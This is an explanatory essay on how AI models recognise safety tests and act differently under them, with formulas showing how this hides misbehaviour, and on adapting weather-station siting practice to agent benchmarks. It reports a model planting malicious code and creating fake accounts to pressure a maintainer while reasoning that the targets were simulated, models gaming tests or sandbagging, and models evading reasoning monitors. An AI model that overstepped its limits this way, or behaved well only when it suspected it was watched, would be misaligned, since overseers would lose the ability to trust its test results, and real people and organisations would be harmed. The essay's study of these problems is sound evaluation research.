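Each *L* is how many times more common a clue is in tests than in real use. Suppose the odds of being in a test start at 1 to 100, and the bland names, the tidy mailbox and the extreme stakes are each five times as common in tests. The odds become 125 to 100, a 56% chance. If an evaluator fixes only the names, the chance falls to 20%, which is still about twenty times the starting figure. Real clues overlap, and models may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows why fixing the most obvious flaw may not be enough.

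AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns developers that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. For example, if an agent deletes a file and the next listing still shows it, the agent can infer that the computer is simulated.

One of the first recorded cases came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text and speculated that someone had inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, the most extreme scenarios were among the main places where the company's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) clearly voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

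### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen from a pool of 28 based on how well each worked on GPT-4.1 and how much it cost to run.

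The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that say "test". Three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each test transcript with each real one gives six pairs. The test transcript has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

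Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They wrote 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of up to five for each model. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest. The transcripts differ from Needham's, so comparing the two studies' figures doesn't show how much models improved.

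Li and colleagues found two biases in the earlier approach. The first comes from using a fixed set of questions, which suits some models better than others and lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. The second comes from the real transcripts, which usually contain replies from several models. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts from all six, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The transcript's source model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. An evaluator who collects real conversations mostly from Claude could therefore make every judge seem better at recognising tests than one who collects them from GPT.

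A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. On a set of software repairs and a set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but it usually did when asked where the exchange came from. So GPT-5.4 could treat a task as practical work and still recognise that it came from a benchmark.

Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one without being asked. But the question itself may make the model more likely to judge that it is being tested. If this raises every score equally, the AUROC doesn't change, which is why they prefer it to a simple percentage. They also have to assume that the model answers honestly, which no one has tested.

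### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on tests for scheming (secretly working towards a goal of its own). Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

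This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention suspicion less than 1% of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, asks developers to keep models' reasoning readable because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it.

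Models' written reasoning is already becoming less informative. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes out less of its reasoning in general. Astra may therefore suspect a test more often than its written reasoning shows. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests considerably less useful.

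A model can also comment on testing more often without a large change in how it reasons about tests. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to any large change in the model's reasoning.

### Examining internal activity

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. They can record the lists for many test transcripts and many real ones, then look for a weighted sum that comes out high for one group and low for the other:

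score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*s are the activations and the *w*s are the weights that best separate the groups. Researchers call this a linear probe. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that a probe could detect evaluation awareness inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internals are public. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

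Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that they revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested during checks before its release. *Overview*, from the same online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts.

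Outside evaluators usually can't do any of this, because companies rarely let them see the internals of their best models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

The highest published rate is 96%, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release. In that share of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The finding matters beyond the specialists who can apply to use Mythos, because the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing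 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. A careful model might consider this in nearly every conversation and usually conclude that it isn't. The 96% would be much more informative alongside the same figure for ordinary use.

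Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company got it. An AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked the model's awareness to a particular choice it made. The rates for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

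The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it measures something narrower, and the two organisations also used different scenarios. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. As the scoring is described, a transcript could reach a 6 because the model behaved better, behaved worse or simply mentioned its suspicion. The complaint is fair, because readers need to know which it was to adjust the safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

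### From noticing to acting

Awareness by itself does no harm to a measurement. The damage depends on how differently the model acts when it notices. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which it does, *a* its rate of misbehaviour when aware and *u* its rate when unaware. Then

measured rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*

Take an invented model that misbehaves 1% of the time when aware and 10% when unaware, and that recognises 90% of tests:

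0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.9% + 1.0% = 1.9%

If this model never suspects a test during real work, it will misbehave there 10% of the time. That is more than five times the measured rate, and more test runs would not correct the error.

An evaluator who knew which runs the model had recognised could set them aside and use the rest. This gets harder as recognition improves. The table assumes 1,000 runs of the same model, with exactly a tenth of the unaware runs going wrong:

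| Share of tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour | Unaware runs left | 95% range for the unaware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 500 | 8–13% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 100 | 5–18% |
| 96% | 1.4% | 40 | 3–24% |

False alarms matter too. If the model also suspects a test in a share *q* of its real work, its real rate of misbehaviour is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*u*, and

real rate − measured rate = (*r* − *q*)(*u* − *a*)

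With *q* at 20%, the real rate is 8.2%, and the test understates it by 6.3 percentage points. If *q* were 90%, like *r*, the test would be accurate, because the model would be equally likely to treat either situation as a test. The model's ability to tell the two situations apart distorts the result. The AUROC measures this ability, but the 96% figure alone does not.

Sorting transcripts by whether the model voiced suspicion can bias estimates of *a* and *u*, because suspicion is most common in extreme scenarios, which may also provoke the most misbehaviour. Suppose evaluators run 100 extreme scenarios, which cause misbehaviour 10% of the time, and 100 ordinary ones, which cause it 2% of the time. The model recognises 90 of the extreme scenarios and 10 of the ordinary ones as tests, and recognition has no effect on its behaviour. The aware runs will show 9.2% misbehaviour and the unaware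 runs 2.8%, so awareness will seem to have more than tripled the rate.

Better experiments keep the scenario the same and change the model's awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several, including Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), Hua and colleagues (2025) and two by Anthropic. In each, researchers strengthened or weakened the internal pattern linked to awareness while the model ran, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. This is good evidence that awareness can change behaviour, though the size of the change varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses far more awareness than its earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

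The May and June digest reports another experiment, in which training models on text about how evaluations work made them score as safer on benchmarks. The same training, or training on text about how people monitor a model's reasoning, also led models to evade monitors, so the safer scores offer little reassurance.

### The stated purpose of a task

A model's performance might also depend on what it thinks the work is for. Another invented model completes 50 of 200 coding tasks when the evaluator describes them as safety research, and 80 when the evaluator describes the same tasks as ordinary product work. An evaluator who used only the first description would underestimate the model's coding ability, and a larger machine or a better harness would not correct the mistake.

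This could happen even if the model never suspected a test. Running the same tasks under two descriptions would reveal the gap but not its cause. The model might object to the work, or the first description might have made the tasks harder to understand.

### More realistic scenarios

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues that a model is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI built the simulation on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing models' behaviour, and copied the way Claude Code communicates with a model.

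*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* reports that models could barely do better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from AISI's real Claude Code sessions. In pairwise comparisons with sessions from standard Petri, the models judged AISI's simulated sessions less test-like 74% of the time. The digest infers that any remaining awareness of being tested comes from the task and not from the software around it.

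A later UK AISI test made the task itself less contrived. Researchers generated sessions in which an assistant had already begun to sabotage the work, then had the model being tested take over at different points. The model could correct the sabotage, ignore it or take it further. Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. AISI still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of these results.

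Some clues can't be removed. A chance to sabotage a laboratory or steal a company's secrets is rare in real life, so a model that gets one has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the evaluator makes the mailbox. Evaluators also have to check realism again with each new model, because a simulation that fools one may not fool its successor. And a model may recognise a test without saying so. Souly and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell tests from real use when asked.

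### Tests built from real usage

Evaluators can avoid inventing scenarios by starting from real conversations. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described one way to do this for OpenAI in 2025. They take a user's conversation with an earlier model, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. The names, typing errors and stakes are genuine. According to the May and June digest, replaying conversations this way, and simulating deployment, measures misbehaviour more accurately than earlier methods.

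However, the old model's replies remain in the conversation and may look odd to the new model. Li and colleagues deleted and rewrote up to nine of the final messages. The identity of the original model still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and this share did not fall steadily as they rewrote more messages.

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. If the new model runs a command that the old one never tried, the record contains no response to it, so someone has to supply one. A simulated response may contradict the rest of the session, giving the model the kind of clue that it is being tested that replaying was meant to avoid.

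Rare misbehaviour also takes many conversations to find. By the same reasoning as for clean transcripts, ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations, and more if dangerous situations are rare. A large AI company has that many, but most outside testers don't. Li and colleagues had to collect theirs from public sources, which are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

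### Reducing awareness inside the model

Evaluators can also use the experiments that change a model's internal activity to test models. They weaken the pattern linked to awareness of being tested, run the same scenarios and see whether misbehaviour increases. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview before releasing it. The method estimates *u* without a perfectly realistic scenario.

Weakening a model's internal pattern for "this is a test" produces a model that isn't quite the one people will use. The pattern may also carry other ideas, such as caution or the sense that something is strange, and weakening those could itself cause misbehaviour. Evaluators can check for this by making an unrelated change of the same size. If that raises misbehaviour just as much, awareness of the test probably wasn't the reason. Evaluators also can't be sure they have found every form that awareness takes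 inside the model, so finding no change in misbehaviour is weaker evidence than finding an increase.

Developers can also train the model to act the same whether or not it suspects a test, without trying to reduce its awareness. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, allows a model to say it suspects a test but adds that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". If training achieved this fully, *a* would equal *u* and recognition would no longer matter. This is hard to confirm, because a model that has learned to be consistent only in tests it can recognise would give the same results.

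### Suspecting a test during real events

One reason to treat consequences as real is that a test can affect real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

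AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to plant malicious code in other people's software. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but live internet access makes a test more dangerous as well as more realistic.

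In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The belief in a simulation seems to have sometimes been more an excuse for attacking than the reason for it.

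A model that can convince itself during a test that nothing is real can do the same in real use. This weakens a common defence of bad test results, that the model misbehaved only because it recognised that the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Testing the newer models in the same scenarios with their awareness reduced would help show which explanation is right.

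## Which siting rules carry over to AI evaluation

A siting rule is worth copying only if the reason it works for weather instruments also holds for AI models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a compact way to check. They write the logic of a benchmark as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* is a set of extra assumptions, *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and ∧ means "and". A reading of 6 m/s on a 10-metre mast supports a conclusion about the region's wind only if nothing nearby is slowing the air. Clearance distances exist to make that assumption true. The meteorologists' other devices protect assumptions too, and AI evaluators sometimes rely on the same ones.

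### Clearance distances

Clearance distances work because an obstacle's effect on the air fades with distance. Computing limits are somewhat similar. For a task that needs 2 GB of memory, a 6 GB limit interferes less than a 2.1 GB limit. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Benchmarks as Software* when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, raising limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader had needed. But an agent may try several approaches before one works, so it can need far more than a solution whose author already knew the answer. The factor of 1.5 is therefore a minimum that leaves some of the effect in place, like WMO's ten-heights rule for wind.

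The idea of a safe distance does not carry over to test answers. NIST once let agents use the internet during SWE-bench Verified to install software packages, but this also gave them a way to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. NIST now suggests closing such loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the task, and standardising what agents may use on each benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler leak in KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics chips. The correct results stayed in the chip's memory, where an agent could read them.

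Clearance rules keep an anemometer out of the wakes of nearby obstacles. Evaluators need a similar clearance between an agent and the answer, but they have to recheck it with each new model because an agent, unlike a wake, may search for the answer.

### Shielding

A thermometer screen has to block sunlight but let air through, and an agent's container has to be similarly selective. It should cut off the web but still supply the packages a task needs. It should also allow brief surges in memory use without giving the agent so much memory that the task becomes easier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench tried to find this balance for version 4.0 by running the tasks with very generous resources, then choosing reasonable settings that left the scores unchanged.

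Time limits need the same care. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than a simpler one called Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers made the time limits 32 times longer. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5. Codex had scored higher under the original limits mainly because it was faster, not because it was more skilled.

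The same time limit can constrain one model more than another. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Shielding does less to hide the fact that a model is being tested, because an unusual task can still give the test away.

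### Site records

The station logbook carries over better than any other meteorological practice. It is useful because a station's surroundings can change while the instrument stays the same, and software environments change constantly. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and 12 of those involved packages, websites or online services that had changed after the benchmark's release. In OSWorld, an older test of everyday computer work, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part of the test by 28 points.

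AI evaluators can keep better records than a weather station because they can store an exact copy of the environment. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) records the versions of its harness, tools and task files as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. It also separates genuine failures from runs interrupted by an outside fault. If faults keep occurring for a combination of model and harness, the researchers report that combination as not comparable.

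Missing records can make a result impossible to interpret. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes 28 prompts on which both systems under study failed. The records did not show whether the tasks were too hard or the systems lacked something they needed. The paper recommends linking every score to its settings, its resource use and the reason the run ended.

Users can tell from Terminal-Bench's version number which old results they can still use. A change to the agent's environment raises the first number, and everyone has to rerun the test. A change to the grader raises the second, and evaluators can regrade the work they already have. Minor changes raise the third, and old scores remain valid. Meteorologists have no equivalent of regrading, since they cannot measure past weather again with a better thermometer.

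Models that run on a company's servers are harder to document, because the company can change them without telling anyone. *InfraBench* (2026) excludes services that pick a model automatically, since they may switch models without notice.

### Side-by-side comparison

Meteorologists run an old screen and a new thermometer together for a year or two because the weather never repeats. AI tasks can be rerun, so evaluators can compare an old setup with a new one whenever they have the resources. They can also run two identical setups first to measure how much scores vary by chance, as the researchers near Turin did with their thermometers.

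Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs. The line that best fitted the results, in percentage points, was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that had scored 50% should therefore score about 54% on the new version. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above its predicted score and rose three places, while GPT-5.4 in Codex scored below its prediction. The two weakest agents' scores went down. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. The overall ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change.

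The comparison works at least as well as it does in meteorology, but the measured difference applies only to the agents that were compared. Using the line to convert a twentieth agent's old score could give a result that is wrong by several points.

### Reference stations

The US Climate Reference Network is a useful standard partly because meteorologists agree on where its stations should stand, and partly because they know how large its thermometers' errors can be. AI evaluators can reach a similar agreement about how to set up test environments, but they can't know the size of their measurement errors in the same way.

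AI evaluators have begun to check their setups. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tests whether a local setup reproduces the results of one hosted scorer, and measures how much a fixed agent's results vary between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is guidance from government institutes, does not cover agents. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean that they are using a degraded copy of the model.

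Such checks can reveal a fault in the local setup, but a perfect local copy will reproduce any fault in the official setup. The trial at Strathfield Turgiss had the same weakness because its standard was doubtful.

### Statistical correction

Meteorologists can correct wind readings for rough ground because the logarithmic wind profile holds over many kinds of land. No comparable law relates a model's score to the memory or time available to it. The statistical models that NIST tried on 22 language models often give better estimates of uncertainty, but NIST applied them to question-and-answer benchmarks, and they don't measure how a tight memory limit affected a coding agent.

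Homogenisation also transfers poorly. It attributes a jump in one station's readings to the station rather than the weather if neighbouring stations show no jump, which works because neighbours have the same weather. AI models have no equivalent shared influence, so if a company's new model scores 8 points higher than its last one while other companies' scores stay the same, the evaluator can't assume that the environment caused the jump.

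Evaluators could get some of the same benefit by rerunning one unchanged model every month. Suppose it scores about 54% from January to June and 47% in July, and identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two single runs should differ by about 2 points, so a drop of 7 almost certainly means the environment has changed. Evaluators shouldn't add 7 points to every other model's July score, because the change may have affected those models differently. But they can find the fault and rerun July's tests, whereas meteorologists can't remeasure past weather, which is largely why they developed statistical corrections.

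### What existing guidance covers

Official guidance mentions the evaluation environment but sets few limits on it. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, draft guidance for people who test language models and agents. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks that suit the evaluation's purpose, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

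The NIST draft acknowledges that an analysis may not account for "task environmental conditions". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this passage and proposes that evaluators vary these conditions by rewording the instructions, reordering the data and making online services fail, then report how much the results change. The Princeton researchers did this with 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often coped well with real infrastructure faults but failed when someone merely rephrased a request.

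WMO asks stations to share one standard exposure, whereas the Princeton approach samples many exposures. Sampling helps a buyer who wants to know how an agent will perform in an untidy office. It is less useful for comparing two laboratories' scores unless both make the same changes.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is more specific about the test environment. Benchmark builders should state tool versions, keep online services available, clear data from earlier tasks, isolate the agent from the answers and freeze the environment at release. They should also investigate odd results, such as an easy task that every agent fails. Anthropic similarly advises that if a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is probably broken.

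Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task setup, seven had faults in scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In one test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Other researchers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) audits its own benchmark and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

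The checklist has no item on memory or processing power, and it assesses the benchmark as designed, not as each laboratory runs it. Two laboratories could therefore use very different machines to run a benchmark that earned full marks on the checklist. This is like a weather service inspecting a thermometer without visiting the station.

In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a rule for the machines that run AI evaluations. A benchmark should state two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed minimum and a maximum at which the system stops the run. Its builders should choose them so that scores at the two limits agree within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the minimum met this test.

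The proposal has a weakness, because noisy measurements agree more easily than precise ones. If identical runs have a standard deviation *σ*, and the evaluator averages *n* runs at each setting, the 95% margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × *σ* × √(2/*n*)

If *σ* is 1.5 points, the margin is 4.2 points for one run at each setting, 1.9 for five runs and 1.3 for ten. An evaluator who ran the test once at each setting could find a 4-point difference and still report that the scores agreed. A stricter rule would require the whole range of likely differences to fall within a stated limit, such as 2 points.

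Reporting has no common standard either. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the test code, and all relevant settings. It also asks them to report any model output that expresses suspicion of being tested, though its recommendations do not cover tests of how a model tends to behave. Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo point out that AI evaluation still has no generally established protocol.

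Developers who report the computing resources used in their tests set their own allocations. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 2 processors and 8 GB of memory per task for most coding tests, but 32 processors and 48 GB for Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is more than many developers disclose, but the figures don't show whether a run was allowed to briefly exceed its allocation or how many points the larger machine added.

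### A draft scheme for one coding test

WMO's classes reduce a long site description to one digit. Something similar might help readers of AI scores, if different assessors would give the same setup the same class. Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex sort all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks by type of fault, and the two agreed fairly well (*κ* = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Cheaper models agreed less, even on whether a task had a fault. On part of another benchmark, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the AI auditors flagged but also found faults the auditors had missed. AI could therefore do much of the inspection, with a person making the final decision.

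The scheme below is an illustration that no standards body has proposed. It covers an invented test in which an agent repairs software, and it has one measurand for each kind of evaluation:

- **Capability:** the share of tasks that a named model in a named harness can solve when neither the machine nor the clock gets in its way.
- **Behaviour:** how often the same agent, in real work, would report a repair as finished when it knows that the tests are failing.

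A setup gets a separate class for each, the best one whose conditions it fully meets. A dagger (†) marks entries supported by measurements.

| Capability class | Memory and time | Answers | Grader | Error the setup may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scores at floor and ceiling agree within 2 points, with 95% confidence † | out of reach, and transcripts checked † | someone who has never seen the original fix has passed every task | 2 points |
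| 2 | no significant difference between floor and ceiling, with at least five runs of each † | out of reach † | reference solution passes, with 1.5 times the resources it needs | 3 points |
| 3 | floor and ceiling published but not compared | out of reach † | reference solution passes | 6 points † |
| 4 | only one limit published | may be within reach | reference solution passes | 20 points † |
| 5 | anything worse, or no record | no rule | no rule | no estimate |

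The 6-point figure is the gap between Anthropic's strictest and most generous settings on Terminal-Bench. The 20-point figure is roughly what Composer 2.5 lost on SWE-Bench Pro when Jain blocked access to the answers. Both are large effects from single studies, so they are rough upper limits, like WMO's figures. The 3-point figure has weaker support because it is a judgement Anthropic based on its experiments. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of smaller leads until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

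The factor of 1.5 is a convention, and nobody has measured how much error it prevents. Having a newcomer solve each task is also a convention with an unmeasured effect on error, although the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro used this check. Class 1 has a stated error because readers could take WMO's blank entries for its best classes to mean zero error.

For behaviour, the main problem is that the model may act differently when it recognises a test. The test then understates the real rate of misbehaviour by (*r* − *q*)(*u* − *a*), where *r* and *q* are the shares of test and real sessions that the model takes for tests, and *a* and *u* are its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't suspect one. For a model that simply sorts sessions into "test" and "real", the AUROC equals ½ + (*r* − *q*)/2. Therefore

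understatement = (2 × AUROC − 1) × (*u* − *a*)

An AUROC of 0.6 hides 20% of the gap between unsuspecting and suspicious behaviour, and one of 0.9 hides 80%. This gives the behaviour classes a rough scale:

| Behaviour class | AUROC for telling test sessions from real ones | Share of the gap hidden | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.6 | up to 20% | sessions rerun with the model's awareness weakened |
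| 2 | up to 0.7 | up to 40% | sessions rerun with the model's awareness weakened |
| 3 | up to 0.8 | up to 60% | voiced suspicion reported |
| 4 | up to 0.9 | up to 80% | voiced suspicion reported |
| 5 | above 0.9, or not measured | possibly all of it | nothing |

None of these entries has a dagger. The percentages come from the formula, and no experiment has checked whether false reports of success vary with AUROC in this way. A model may also notice less during a task than when an evaluator asks it directly. If so, the test would hide less than the table suggests.

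### Two invented setups

A large developer runs the test on its own machines and guarantees each agent 4 GB of memory, with a limit of 12 GB. The developer has blocked web access, removed the later history and checked the transcripts. An engineer who had never seen the fixes has passed every task. The average score is 61.2% over five runs with a 4 GB limit and 61.8% over five runs with a 12 GB limit.

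With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference is 0.6 ± 1.9 points, or between −1.3 and 2.5. The difference isn't significant, but the range extends beyond 2 points, which puts the setup in class 2 for capability. If ten runs at each limit gave the same averages, the range would narrow to between −0.7 and 1.9, and the setup would be in class 1.

To test behaviour, the developer writes scenarios in which no repair can succeed and counts how often the agent claims success anyway. The model distinguishes these scenarios from real sessions with an AUROC of 0.86. The developer reports suspicion expressed in the model's output, so the setup is in class 4 for behaviour.

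A university lab has less money but better material, because volunteers have donated real coding sessions. The lab lets the agent take over just after a repair has failed, on a rented machine with ordinary internet access. The AUROC is 0.66. The model's internals are public, so the lab can also rerun the sessions with the model's awareness weakened. This setup is in class 2 for behaviour. To test capability, the lab uses public repair tasks on the same machine with a published limit of 8 GB. This second setup is in class 4 because the agent could find the original fixes online.

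Suppose the model falsely claims success 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. The developer's setup could then understate the real rate by 0.72 × 9 = 6.5 percentage points, and the lab's by 0.32 × 9 = 2.9 percentage points.

Internet access makes the lab's sessions more realistic but spoils its capability scores, just as a clearing in a wood suits a rain gauge but not an anemometer. A single class for each setup would be 4 in both cases and would hide the fact that each setup suits one measurement but not the other. Publishing the reason with the class, as in "capability 4, web open", should also make people less likely to treat the class as a grade for the whole laboratory, a mistake they have often made with WMO's classes.

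### Ability without tools

Critics could object that a district's air has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but a model has no coding ability apart from its tools and the effort it can put in. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no combination of model and harness was best at everything. When they ran one model in nine harnesses, its average correctness over 23 benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77. This difference of about 35 points is far larger than the usual gap between leading models, though Wang and colleagues call the range limited.

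Many evaluators already measure the model and its harness together. *InfraBench* treats a harness's default settings as part of what it tests, and Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for each pairing of model and agent software. WMO's reference wind is a similar solution, since wind near the ground has no single speed either.

The objection still rules out treating one score as the ability of the model itself. AI evaluators also lack the formula that meteorologists have for converting between conditions, but they can measure the whole curve of score against time. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the usual time, the agents' scores rose at different speeds and levelled off at different heights. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks early, while some smaller models kept improving but levelled off lower. A buyer can learn more from such a curve than from a score at one arbitrary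 time limit.

### The missing reference environment

The analogy also seems to need an AI equivalent of the open field, but real jobs differ too much for any single computer setup to represent them all. NIST appears to be moving away from universal tests. ANSI (2026) reports that another NIST draft, published in August, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

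But the open field is also a convention that doesn't suit every purpose. A company that wants an agent for its own code can use its own computers as the reference environment, and needs a shared one only to compare its results with other people's.

The objection is stronger for accuracy. Meteorologists can put limits on the error of a fan-ventilated thermometer, but AI evaluators have no independent measure of coding ability with which to do the same for a setup. A class 1 rating in the draft scheme would therefore show that several known disturbances are small, but not that the score is correct.

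### A subject that reacts

A model may act differently in a test, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. This difference weakens the analogy more than the other objections do.

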